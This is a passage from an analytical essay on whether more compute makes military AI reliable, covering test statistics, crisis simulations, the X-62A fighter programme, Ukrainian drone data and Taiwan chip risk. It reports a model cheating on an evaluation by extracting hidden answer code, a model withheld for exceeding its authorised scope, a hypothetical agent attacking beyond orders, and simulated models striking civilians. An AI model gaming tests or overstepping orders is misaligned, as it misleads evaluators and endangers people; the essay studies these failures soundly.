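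The risk of failure may not even fall during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the risk stays constant within each task. After the first hour, most of the attempts that haven't failed are at easy tasks, so the average risk across the remaining attempts falls even though the risk within each task hasn't changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a horizon curve like METR's can hide this effect, and that in many cases a constant, falling or rising risk would produce the same curve.

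Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these possibilities. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models in METR's original data. In the larger task set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human times. Both results rest on assumptions that researchers can't verify from the data, so they don't yet know whether agents fail at long tasks because errors accumulate or because some of those tasks are beyond them.

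### Failing at the same task every time

Models tend to succeed at a given task either every time or never. If a model's attempts at a task were independent of one another, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data should have been all successes or all failures. Zhao, citing Fithian's analysis, reports that 83% were.

Two systems with a reliability of 90% can therefore behave very differently. One might succeed nine times out of ten at every task, while another always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth. An army could run the first system three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 97% of the time. Repeated runs of the second system would give the same wrong answer on the tenth task, so its users would be better off identifying that task and giving it to a person.

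Current models seem closer to the second kind. In an office, that may help, because staff can learn which jobs to keep for themselves. In war, an enemy can search for the tasks the system fails and make them common. If a vision model always misses trucks parked under netting, the enemy will put more trucks under netting, and a reliability of 90% measured before the war could fall to 45% within weeks.

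### What it takes to demonstrate 99.9%

A commander who wants proof that a system is highly reliable needs many trials, even if the system is very good. If a system fails with probability *f*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that its reliability is at least 99.9%, testers need enough trials without a failure that a system with exactly 99.9% reliability would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. That takes 2,995 trials. Showing 99% takes 299, and showing 95% takes 59. If the system fails once during testing, showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 trials.

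A system that only just meets the standard will probably fail the test, because the test is designed to give such a system only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must fail only about once in 28,000 attempts. The developer has to either build a system that fails nearly 30 times less often than the standard allows or run a much longer test.

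METR's task set is far too small to measure very high reliability. Its researchers wrote in 2025 that they couldn't confidently measure time horizons even at 95% reliability. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't help much, because outcomes repeat. If testers run 500 scenarios six times each and the system nearly always gives the same result on the same scenario, they learn little more from the 3,000 runs than they would from 500.

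The trials also have to match the conditions of use. Suppose a drone's guidance module passes all 3,000 trials in clear weather. Those trials are good evidence of how it performs in clear weather, where its true reliability is 99.9%. But if a tenth of its real flights go through smoke, where it succeeds 60% of the time, its overall reliability is about 96%.

Testers may have to start again when the developer changes the model, since an update can introduce new errors. Completing 3,000 trials within the Pentagon's 30-day target for delivering new commercial models would require 100 trials a day. That is feasible for image recognition, where a computer can score thousands of pictures in an hour, and for a drone module in a war where an army flies thousands of drones a day. But 3,000 one-day staff exercises, run in succession, would take more than eight years. Parnas's objection to missile-defence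 software still applies to a system that advises on nuclear escalation, because nobody can stage a realistic trial.

A model can also get a high test score by cheating. In June METR (2026) evaluated an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. For a military buyer, they should count as failures, because a system can't extract a hidden answer on a battlefield.

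Statistical choices matter too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. That correction alone would shift a forecast by only a few weeks, but it shows how much the results depend on analysts' choices once models can solve most of the tasks in a set.

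### Evidence that reliability rises with scale

People who expect scaling to deliver can accept all of this and still make a good argument that reliability, though hard to prove, has been improving steadily. METR's 2025 study found that 80% horizons had doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207 days. In Ord's model, both trends follow if an agent's failure rate per minute of human work halves about every seven months. The success rate on a task that a model completes 80% of the time would then rise to 89% after one halving, 95% after two and 99% after four or five.

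The apparent stall in 80% horizons around Opus 4.5 also seems to have been brief. Naam reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, nearly nine times the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's change of task set may explain some of the increase, but the increase is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often agents complete real tasks for the company's researchers without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In Ord's terms, the failure rate halved about every seven and a half months for both groups. This is slower than the recent four-month pace on METR's tests, but close to METR's original trend.

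If that pace continued, agents would complete 80% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks around the end of 2027, 99% in late 2030 and 99.9% in late 2032. These dates depend on two estimates by a company with an interest in the result, and on the assumption of a constant failure rate, which Ord no longer holds. The scaling view's forecast is still reasonable for work that resembles AI research. A military planner who believed AI could never become reliable would have to explain why this trend should stop.

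Success rates varied widely around that average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. All three are technical jobs at one company, done for expert users. Success rates could easily vary more in a military headquarters, where the same system might both summarise reports and plan a river crossing.

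The most capable models can also fall short on fairly ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. These results cover only one point in time, so they don't contradict the trend, but they suggest that a record score isn't a reliable sign that a system is ready for use.

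This evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Developers change the training data, algorithms and post-training from one model to the next, as well as the amount of compute. They have made especially large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best when a computer can check them. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. More compute could allow many rounds of useful training for an interceptor, which hits or misses within seconds, but there would be time for very few on a campaign plan, which may take months to succeed or fail.

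Supporters of scaling also reply that 99.9% reliability is often the wrong standard, because people fail too. Ord reads METR's data as showing that its human testers completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and just over 20% of those that took 12 hours. For much military work, the sensible standard is whether the system does better than the person who does the job now. Many systems for paperwork and translation will meet that standard long before they reach 99.9% reliability. The comparison is less favourable where copies of one model would replace thousands of people, since the copies would make the same mistakes.

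### What crisis simulations can show

The first difficulty with strategic AI is defining success, because nobody agrees on what a crisis requires. Researchers have approached this problem by having language models act as governments.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts who played through a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. Those models are now several generations old, but when Kenneth Payne set newer ones against each other in simulated nuclear crises in 2026, they used nuclear weapons in most of the games.

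In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) are hopeful about recent experiments in which versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini acted as opposing leaders. They see evidence that models can now reason strategically and weigh the risks of escalation. That may be right, but models with these abilities could still often resort to nuclear war in simulations. A model can explain deterrence fluently and still choose badly. It may also escalate because it is playing a game, in which nobody dies and the rules may reward winning.

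Such simulations can reveal certain faults. If a model recommends a blockade on one run and negotiations on the next, given identical facts, one answer is probably worse than the other. Researchers can also change an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the country, and see whether the advice changes. But testing for consistency can't identify a model that gives the same wrong advice every time.

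Researchers can test models against rules that every lawful armed force accepts. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. International humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, and Drinkall recorded how often the models chose to strike civilian objects. All three did so, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

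Drinkall also scored how much harm to civilians the models' choices implied. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones. Someone who tested only a model's first recommendation would have seen its most restrained behaviour, but a staff using such a system would consult it repeatedly as a crisis developed.

The study can't show whether more compute would help, because the three models differ in maker, data and training as well as size, and any of these differences could explain why Gemini chose fewer civilian strikes. Drinkall doesn't claim to know the right decision in each crisis, and he tested public models instead of versions adapted for armed forces. His figures are best read as evidence that a buyer choosing between two models is also choosing how much risk to civilians to accept.

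More recent models have not removed this concern. In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals found that commercial models regularly marked protected people and places as military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* notes that the experiment was simplified and did not measure the accuracy of real military targeting.

### Trials of machine-written plans

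Armed forces are already trying to automate course-of-action planning, which falls between narrow tasks and grand strategy. In March 2025 the Pentagon awarded a contract for Thunderforge, a prototype meant to draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames. Drinkall reports that the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to use it first, under human oversight.

Park and colleagues divide planning into four parts: analysing the mission, developing options, comparing them through wargames and choosing one. The whole sequence depends on an estimate of what the enemy is likely to do. They warn that if this estimate is wrong, the manoeuvre plans built on it may fail. A system could therefore do three of the four parts flawlessly and still produce a disastrous plan. Its automated wargame might not reveal the error, since it would probably use the same estimate.

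The US Air Force tested software of this kind in 2025, and accounts of the results differ. One officer said that the software produced options within seconds, but that not all of them were workable. The Air Force later reported that the best software's plans were workable far more often than those of human staff. Both accounts could be accurate, since they may describe different tools and rounds of testing, and the best tool in a trial can be much better than the average one.

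In both cases, a plan counted as workable if reviewers judged it likely to succeed. Such a review is a reasonable way to catch an aircraft without enough fuel or a weapon that can't reach its target, but it is weaker evidence about whether the plan would beat an enemy who reacts. The speed figures are little evidence of reliability, though speed has some value because officers who get ten options in a minute have more time to reject bad ones.

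Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons research agency, note that most details of these systems are secret and that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain limited. Secrecy could hide either a programme well ahead of the published trials or a failure, so it gives no reason to move a forecast in either direction.

### What developers say about their own models

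The companies that build frontier models are best placed to see how they fail. In response to the Vals report, Anthropic repeated its position that today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it fell out with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over terms of use. But a seller usually has a reason to overstate what its product can do, so Anthropic's admission that its product has limits deserves some weight. Its position applies to weapons that act without a person, and it had previously offered its models for targeting software in which people make the decision.

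Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report that drew on The Wall Street Journal.

Reliability includes staying within scope, which time horizons hardly measure. Suppose a commander tells a cyber agent to disable one radar station, and the agent also attacks the power grid that feeds it. A scorer that checks only the radar would record a success, even though the commander may have started a wider war. A more capable agent can do more damage when it exceeds its orders, so the same rate of overstepping could become more dangerous as capability improves.

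OpenAI's decision doesn't show that this problem gets worse with scale. The company may have set a stricter standard than before, and a GPT-6.2 Astra existed by the time Hong ran her tests. Anthropic's statements are also consistent with the upward trend in success rates. A system that completes 46% of its tasks is not fit for an autonomous weapon, but its success rate may still be rising toward 99%. The developers' caution is strong evidence against forecasts of reliable autonomous weapons in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2032.

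### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether more compute makes a system more reliable at a narrow task, such as finding vehicles in drone video. They could train four versions of one model design, each with ten times the compute of the last and as much additional data as the larger model can use. For each version, a separate team would study the previous one for ways to fool it and then prepare new scenes. Everyone would agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, including any action outside the system's orders.

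Suppose the four versions failed 10%, 3.2%, 1% and 0.32% of the time. Each tenfold increase in compute would then cut failures by about two-thirds, even against an opponent who adapts. Getting from 10% to 0.1% would require 10,000 times the compute, which would take five to seven years if compute grows four- to sixfold a year. A forecaster could defend a date on that basis. If the failure rates were instead 10%, 6%, 5% and 4.8%, they would be leveling off well above what is acceptable for a weapon, and adding more compute in the same way would not make the system reliable enough by any date.

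The experiment would be expensive, largely because of the scenes rather than the training. Testers need several thousand independent scenes to measure a failure rate of 0.32% with any precision, and the opposing team has to make new ones each time. Armies with large drone programmes could run the experiment now. A published result of the first kind, repeated for two or three different tasks, should persuade most sceptics that reliability in narrow military work can be forecast from compute.

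No experiment of this sort could settle the matter for strategic AI, but partial tests are possible. An armed force could ask a system for thousands of short forecasts, such as whether a particular brigade will move by Friday, and check whether the events it rates at 90% happen 90% of the time. It could also give commanders plans from the system and from human staff in exercises against live opponents, without telling anyone which was which. Good results would be a reason to listen to the system's advice, but they would not give a success rate for decisions to start, widen or end a war. There are too few such decisions to calculate one, and an enemy who knows that its opponent relies on the system has a reason to act differently.

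## Is there enough data about war to train on?

An experiment like that needs more training data as well as more compute at every step, because under the scaling laws data has to grow about as fast as the model. Developers of language models have met this need mainly with public text, which is finite. In *Will we run out of data*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock of this text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often a model can usefully train on the same text. If 2024 trends continued, developers would run out between 2026 and 2032.

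A model trained on the whole stock of text at 20 tokens per parameter would have 15 trillion parameters and need about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 450 times the compute needed to train a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data. If training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, a 450-fold increase takes 3.4 to 4.4 years. Developers who want a model that takes less compute to run would use up the text sooner, because at 200 tokens per parameter, training on all of it takes a tenth of the compute.

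These dates have moved before. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, a fuller account of the estimate, gives two reasons for the later date. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be good training text, and models can learn from the same text several times, which increased the usable stock of text two- to fivefold.

Reinforcement learning has probably changed the question of whether there is enough data more than any revised estimate of the supply has, because a model's scored attempts at a problem are new training data that nobody had to find or write. Developers who train this way are more likely to run short of problems whose answers a computer can check than of text.

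Synthetic data, which models or simulators generate, can also fill some of the gaps. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) judge that it can't yet replace real combat data, although it is improving rapidly.

### Which military tasks can produce their own data

Code and cyber intrusion are the easiest cases, because a computer can check the result. Developers can set up thousands of practice networks that run the same commercial software as a real target. But these networks may lack an administrator who notices the attack and changes the passwords halfway through.

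Air combat in a simulator is nearly as good. Engineers understand the physics of flight well, and the program tracks which aircraft is behind the other at every moment. Engineers know much less about the enemy's sensors, missiles and tactics, so those parts of the simulation are partly guesswork.

Models that identify targets depend on labels made by people. Once analysts have marked the launchers in a set of pictures, a computer can score a model against those labels in seconds. But if an analyst mistakes a plywood launcher for a real one, the error goes into the training data, and a model that repeats it is marked correct.

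There is hardly any way to check automatically whether a strategy works. Wars are rare and differ greatly, as Lindsay points out, so there are few examples to learn from. An army can run a computer wargame a million times, but someone has to write rules for how a government responds to a blockade. More compute makes the system better at beating the simulated government, but nobody knows how closely that government resembles the real one. General-purpose models don't make up for the missing data either. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that developers trained them largely on the open internet and not on combat data, although armed forces increasingly use them to rank targets and support decisions.

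### From AlphaDogfight to a real fighter

Air combat is a well-documented case of skills moving from simulation to a real machine. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had eight teams train software to fly a simulated F-16 in dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the arena their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the contest. It ran much faster than real time under fixed rules, so the software could fight many bouts and get a clear result from each.

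The laboratory's best agents learned without examples from human pilots. They trained by self-play, fighting earlier versions of themselves. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the software added a copy of it to the pool of opponents and made the task a little harder.

Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, learned in a similar way with more human help. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that it adjusted the flight controls 50 times per simulated second. To do damage, it had to keep its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. An untrained agent almost never does this by chance, so the team added smaller rewards, designed with help from fighter pilots, for useful steps such as getting behind the opponent.

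The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course in all five bouts. A single rented server with eight GPUs could handle a training run, and the basic skills took up to a month to learn. The ordinary processors that ran the flight simulation limited the training speed. So where a good simulator exists, a shortage of recorded combat need not prevent learning, and the compute required can be modest.

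In August 2020 the winning agent also beat an experienced pilot 5–0. But The Washington Times (2024) notes that its developers had not yet trained it to obey the safety rules that the pilot had followed throughout a career. The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, which real pilots have to work out from radar, infrared sensors and what they can see through the canopy.

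When Pope and colleagues moved their agent to a different type of GPU, the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. Over thousands of control steps, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently, and trained the agent on rounded values to keep its behaviour consistent.

DARPA had planned to test agents on small drones next but went straight to a full-sized aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four groups flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the testers met no major problems but found differences from the simulation. The opponents and weapons in these flights were simulated.

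Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed over 100,000 lines of code. By the end, the aircraft was dogfighting a human-piloted F-16. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). The safety pilots could switch off the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

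Agents trained in simulation learned to control a real fighter, the X-62A, but only after months of corrections. It is less clear whether they fought well, because The Washington Times could not get an answer from DARPA or the Air Force's research laboratory about who won. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) reported that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat.

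The Air Force and Lockheed Martin have since at least partly closed the sensor gap. In April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find a T-38 jet and fly into position to attack it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights and says that fitting the agents to the aircraft and testing them on the ground took only three months. The company doesn't report how many attempts failed. Even if none did, 27 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence only that the system is at least about 90% reliable, and only against targets that behave like that T-38.

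The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the next step is to add a radar and a modern data link. AI beat a human in a simulator almost six years before it intercepted a real jet with a real sensor. A forecaster in 2020 who took the simulated victory to mean that AI air combat had arrived would have been far too early, even though the simulation was unusually realistic and the programme had strong support.

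### What armed forces have collected

An army at war has an advantage in tasks that depend on labelled data. On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies could train drone software on the country's battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). He described millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights (Euromaidan Press, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). Ukraine already uses these frames to train networks that detect ground and air targets in Delta, its battle-management system.

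Developers send their training code to a secure platform, which runs it on the video data without letting them copy any, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Steckler and Winter-Levy think this arrangement gives Ukraine lasting leverage, since a partner that leaves loses the new footage it would need to keep its models current.

Steckler reports that Waymo's latest self-driving dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Ukraine could collect more hours of drone video than that in under six months. If each of the roughly 9,000 drones it uses each day recorded 20 minutes of video, it would collect 3,000 hours a day.

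An hour of driving is probably more useful to Waymo than an hour of combat video is to an army, because streets change slowly and other drivers rarely try to deceive the car. War also poses many separate problems. One Ukrainian developer told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed attack drone at long range differs from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal images at night differ from daylight video. Each problem needs its own training and evaluation, so an archive of millions of frames may contain few examples of what a developer needs.

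Developers differ on what makes such an archive valuable. Another Ukrainian, who builds drones for the National Guard, told the same outlet that labelling and cleaning data is among the slowest and most expensive parts of the work, and that good labels matter far more than a good model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, attributes his system's performance partly to the volume of its training data, which runs to millions of videos. Hipp also stresses consistent, high-quality training, so both may be right.

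The United States has more money and compute than Ukraine, but its armed forces have often failed to keep usable records. Colonel Chris Anderson, a US Army product manager, works with Project Linchpin, an Army programme that supplies data, standards and tools for AI. In Breaking Defense's *‘Plug and play’* (2024), he said that Army data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. Even existing labels could be unintelligible outside the unit that made them.

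Anderson described a unit that urgently wanted to find a particular kind of target but had labelled its pictures badly. Linchpin and a contractor spent a lot of time relabelling them and trained a model. The model then failed to work properly on the unit's computers, because the team had trained it on GPUs and the unit's machines used ordinary processors.

Peacetime records can be just as poor. The U.S. Army's *Dirty Data* describes an analysis of 196,516 observations about 4,097 bulldozers. More than 82% of the observations were useless, and the records of about 62% of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies, such as odometer readings that ran backwards. No enemy had interfered with these records. Armies need this kind of data to predict breakdowns, which is supposed to be one of the easier uses of military AI.

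The US Navy collects plenty of data but keeps little of it. Each warship produces about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, according to a Navy official cited by Inside Defense (2024). At that rate, the fleet's 258 ships and 11 aircraft carriers would produce about 40,000 terabytes a day. The Navy kept only "miniscule percentages" of it, largely because the ships lacked storage. When the Navy began shooting down missiles over the Red Sea in late 2023, it needed weeks or months to get the sensor data off a ship. By mid-2024 it was aiming to do this within 24 hours.

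In March 2026 Applied Intuition delivered the first kit meant to collect such data continuously and prepare it for training. In DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026), Jason Brown, who runs the company's defence business, argues that continuous collection is why driverless cars are "a solved problem". His company sells the kit, and Steckler disagrees about the cars, which still struggle in some weather and with unexpected obstacles.

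More data can also create new faults, which researchers call a seesaw effect. Steckler reports that when developers trained autonomous cars on crash data, the cars' evasive manoeuvres became so aggressive that they caused more crashes.

Data from one war may not be useful in another. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that American and Israeli combat data comes largely from overhead surveillance and from operations against weaker opponents, so it can't replace Ukraine's data from a large conventional war. By the same reasoning, video of armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields would probably be of limited use in a naval war in the Pacific.

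### When the enemy changes the picture

Distribution shift can happen without an enemy, as when snow covers a landscape that a model has only seen in summer. A developer can prepare for snow because it doesn't respond to what the model has learned, but an enemy can watch which vehicles get hit and change whatever seems to give them away. Steckler lists methods that both sides use in Ukraine, including inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens, and cloaks that hide a soldier's heat.

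Decoys can make most of a system's alerts wrong even if it recognises real weapons as well as before. For example, a model might search an area containing 10 missile launchers and 500 trucks. It finds 9 of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers, so 9 of its 14 alerts are correct, or 64%. The enemy then puts out 30 plywood launchers, and the model marks 24 of them as real. It still finds the same 9 real launchers, but now only 9 of its 38 alerts are correct, or 24%, and an army that fired one missile at each alert would waste most of them on decoys.

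Camouflage does the opposite by hiding real targets. It also damages the data an army would need to correct a model that misses them. If the model misses a launcher under a new kind of netting, nobody labels the launcher, and the next version trains on an archive that records such launchers as empty woodland.

A change of tactics may be even harder to learn from. An army that used to keep its howitzers in groups of six might scatter them among farm buildings, move them every hour and supply them by motorcycle. Each gun looks the same as before, but the patterns that helped a model predict its location no longer hold.

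### Fitting the model onto the drone

An army with good data and a model that works well in its data centre may still have to shrink the model to run it on a drone. Engineers can cut the number of weights, store each with fewer digits, or feed the model smaller pictures. These changes let the drone use less power and carry lighter hardware, but they usually reduce accuracy. Steckler reports a loss of roughly 30% for the best object-detection models on small devices, and any loss from smoke or decoys would add to that.

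More data can only partly make up for a small model. In the scaling law for language models, the penalty for having too few parameters stays the same however much data the developer adds. With the corrected constants, a model with 1 billion parameters has a size penalty of about 0.36, while Chinchilla's size and data penalties add up to less than half that. Image models have different constants, but a drone maker faces the same kind of limit because the drone's battery and chip limit the model's size.

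The kind of model also matters. Steckler cites studies suggesting that the object detectors armies usually put on drones have almost stopped improving on the leading tests. Telling a wrecked tank from a working one, or a soldier from a farmer, may require models that combine images with reasoning in language. These models are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations, and on a drone they take far longer to decide than combat allows. Better chips are reducing this delay, and it is shorter on larger aircraft, which can carry more powerful computers.

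### Whether retraining can keep up

People who expect AI to work in war can answer that a model doesn't have to handle every future trick if it learns each new one before the enemy gains much from it. Ukraine's archive grows every day, and Steckler and Winter-Levy note that operators with combat experience label it. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that this "constant updating" is Ukraine's advantage over Western developers, who rely on satellite images and mock targets. The X-62A's engineers have shown that a team can reprogram agents almost daily, even on a piloted aircraft.

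Whether new data can keep a model reliable depends on how often the enemy adapts and how quickly engineers can retrain the model. Suppose a drone model recognises 90% of familiar targets, but only 50% after the enemy changes its camouflage, until engineers retrain it. If the enemy makes a change every 60 days and retraining takes 14 days, the model recognises about 81% of targets on average. If the enemy makes a change every 20 days, the average drops to 62%. Cutting the retraining time to 3 days would then raise it to 84%.

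More compute shortens training, but the other steps may take longer. Someone has to notice that the model is missing targets, gather enough pictures of the new camouflage and label them correctly. A drone that loses its link may leave no video of whatever fooled it. Testers then have to check that the new version still detects targets under the old camouflage, and crews have to load it onto thousands of drones of different makes. AI could speed up several of these steps, especially labelling, if people check a sample of its work.

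Ukraine could test the reply with data it already has. It could score the model it used in January on labelled video from each later week of the year, alongside the version in use that week. The January model's scores would show how quickly battlefield data becomes less useful. The newer versions' scores would show whether retraining restores accuracy after each enemy change, and how many days that takes. Analysts would have to label a random sample of all the video, because using only clips in which a model had found something would leave out targets that every version missed.

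If accuracy returned to about 90% within days of every change, the case for retraining would be strong, at least for that task in a long war. If each recovery took longer than the last or stopped at a lower level, the enemy would be adapting faster than the model, and a larger archive alone would not reverse that. An army at peace can only approximate this test. It can assign a team of its own soldiers to fool the model and give them time to get good at it.

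## What a Taiwan crisis would do to the timeline

Retraining and larger training runs both need accelerators, and a crisis over Taiwan could stop most new ones from reaching buyers. Accelerators already in data centres would keep working, so armed forces would keep the AI they had but lose the growth in compute that dated forecasts assume. The size of the loss would depend on what China does, which could range from a few weeks of customs inspections to a war that destroys the chip factories.

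### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a customs quarantine, China claims the right to inspect ships bound for Taiwan and turns some of them away. In a scenario from the German Marshall Fund (2026), Chinese ships and aircraft surround the island after deadly clashes and try to quarantine its main ports. American warships escort merchant vessels through without incident, and the conflict lasts several weeks. A quarantine would delay fuel and materials more than finished chips, which are light enough to fly out while the airports stay open. If China let tankers through, chip factories could run almost normally, and forecasts would barely change.

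China can also apply pressure without stopping ships. In August 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that Chinese customs were holding up germanium and quartz materials bound for Taiwan, delaying makers of chip equipment by months. A Taiwanese executive said the island had no other source of quartz pure enough for chipmaking. But the largest known deposits are in the United States, which sent Taiwan only 0.14% of its quartz exports in 2024, so Taiwan may eventually find new suppliers. Since June China's coast guard has kept a permanent patrol in waters up to 200 nautical miles east of Taiwan, which could make it easier to begin inspections at short notice.

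A blockade stops merchant ships by force. *Lights Out?* describes a wargame that the think tank CSIS ran 26 times, in which the blockade begins when China's coast guard and maritime militia board and seize vessels. Taiwan's navy and coast guard simulated escorting a merchant ship in August to practise a response (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan holds naval drill during war games*).

Electricity would probably fail first. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*. Liquefied natural gas produced 48% of its electricity in 2025, and Miller, in *Usines de puces électroniques*, puts the stock of gas at about 11 days. Once the gas ran out, TSMC, which uses about 10% of the island's electricity, would need roughly a fifth of what was left. Taiwan could burn more coal and oil, but those come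 by ship too. The government would soon have to choose between powering the fabs and powering everything else, so in a strict blockade chip production could drop within weeks. Even short power failures are a problem for a fab. During blackouts in 2021, TSMC's voltage dropped and it had to use backup generators to keep production going.

Chip buyers would have a little longer. Semafor's *The Strait of Hormuz closure is a crisis — and a wake-up call* cites a 2022 study which found that American technology companies had enough chips for only a few months. If the blockade ended with the fabs intact, they could restart, and the loss would be roughly the output missed during the shutdown. But the blockade might escalate. Semafor warns that American escorts could set off a shooting war, though escorts meet no resistance in the German Marshall Fund's scenario.

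An invasion could immediately stop Taiwan's chip production for years. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip industry. Capturing the fabs intact might not help China much. Much of TSMC's lead reportedly comes from its engineers' skill and from knowledge that only a few people have, and China would struggle to win their cooperation after a war. The fabs would still need foreign machines and spare parts. For every other country, capture would reduce supply nearly as much as destruction.

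### What happened to chips when Hormuz closed

The 2026 war with Iran was a partial test, as it closed the Strait of Hormuz to most commercial shipping. Taiwan had bought a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar, along with much of the helium its chip factories use. In a March headline, Tom's Hardware described the closure as "days away from crippling" Taiwan's chip industry. The strait was still closed when Chatham House published *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) on 22 April.

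The industry was not crippled. TSMC later reported a record third-quarter profit, and its managers complained of too many orders. Chip prices were rising, so profit is an imperfect measure of production, but a long stoppage would surely have reduced profits.

Taiwan had several ways to soften the shock. Its 11 days of gas would last about a month if it lost only the third of its supply that came from the Gulf. The government said it had secured enough gas and oil to last until mid-May, and it had contracts for more American gas from June. According to Mint's *The Iran war puts a spotlight on Taiwan risk*, Taiwan also had at least three months of oil in storage and began restarting coal plants, 40% of which normally stand idle.

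Helium was harder to replace because fabs need months to approve a new supplier. Miller expected a shortage if Qatar's exports did not resume by the end of April, and in May the Stimson Center still described supply as severely restricted. In Tom's Hardware, a Bloomberg analyst predicted that chipmakers facing a shortage would save helium for their most profitable products, which are AI chips. Accelerators would therefore be among the last products to be affected.

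All these remedies depend on ships reaching Taiwan. The closure is good evidence about a quarantine that lets fuel through, but weak evidence about a blockade, which would cut off both the Gulf's gas and its replacements. The closure also left Taiwan free to export. Governments softened the oil shock by releasing 400 million barrels from their reserves, but Mint points out that no such reserve exists for chips. Chatham House adds that buyers can't easily substitute one chip for another, because they may have to change their software and get it certified again.

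### How likely a crisis is, and what 2027 means

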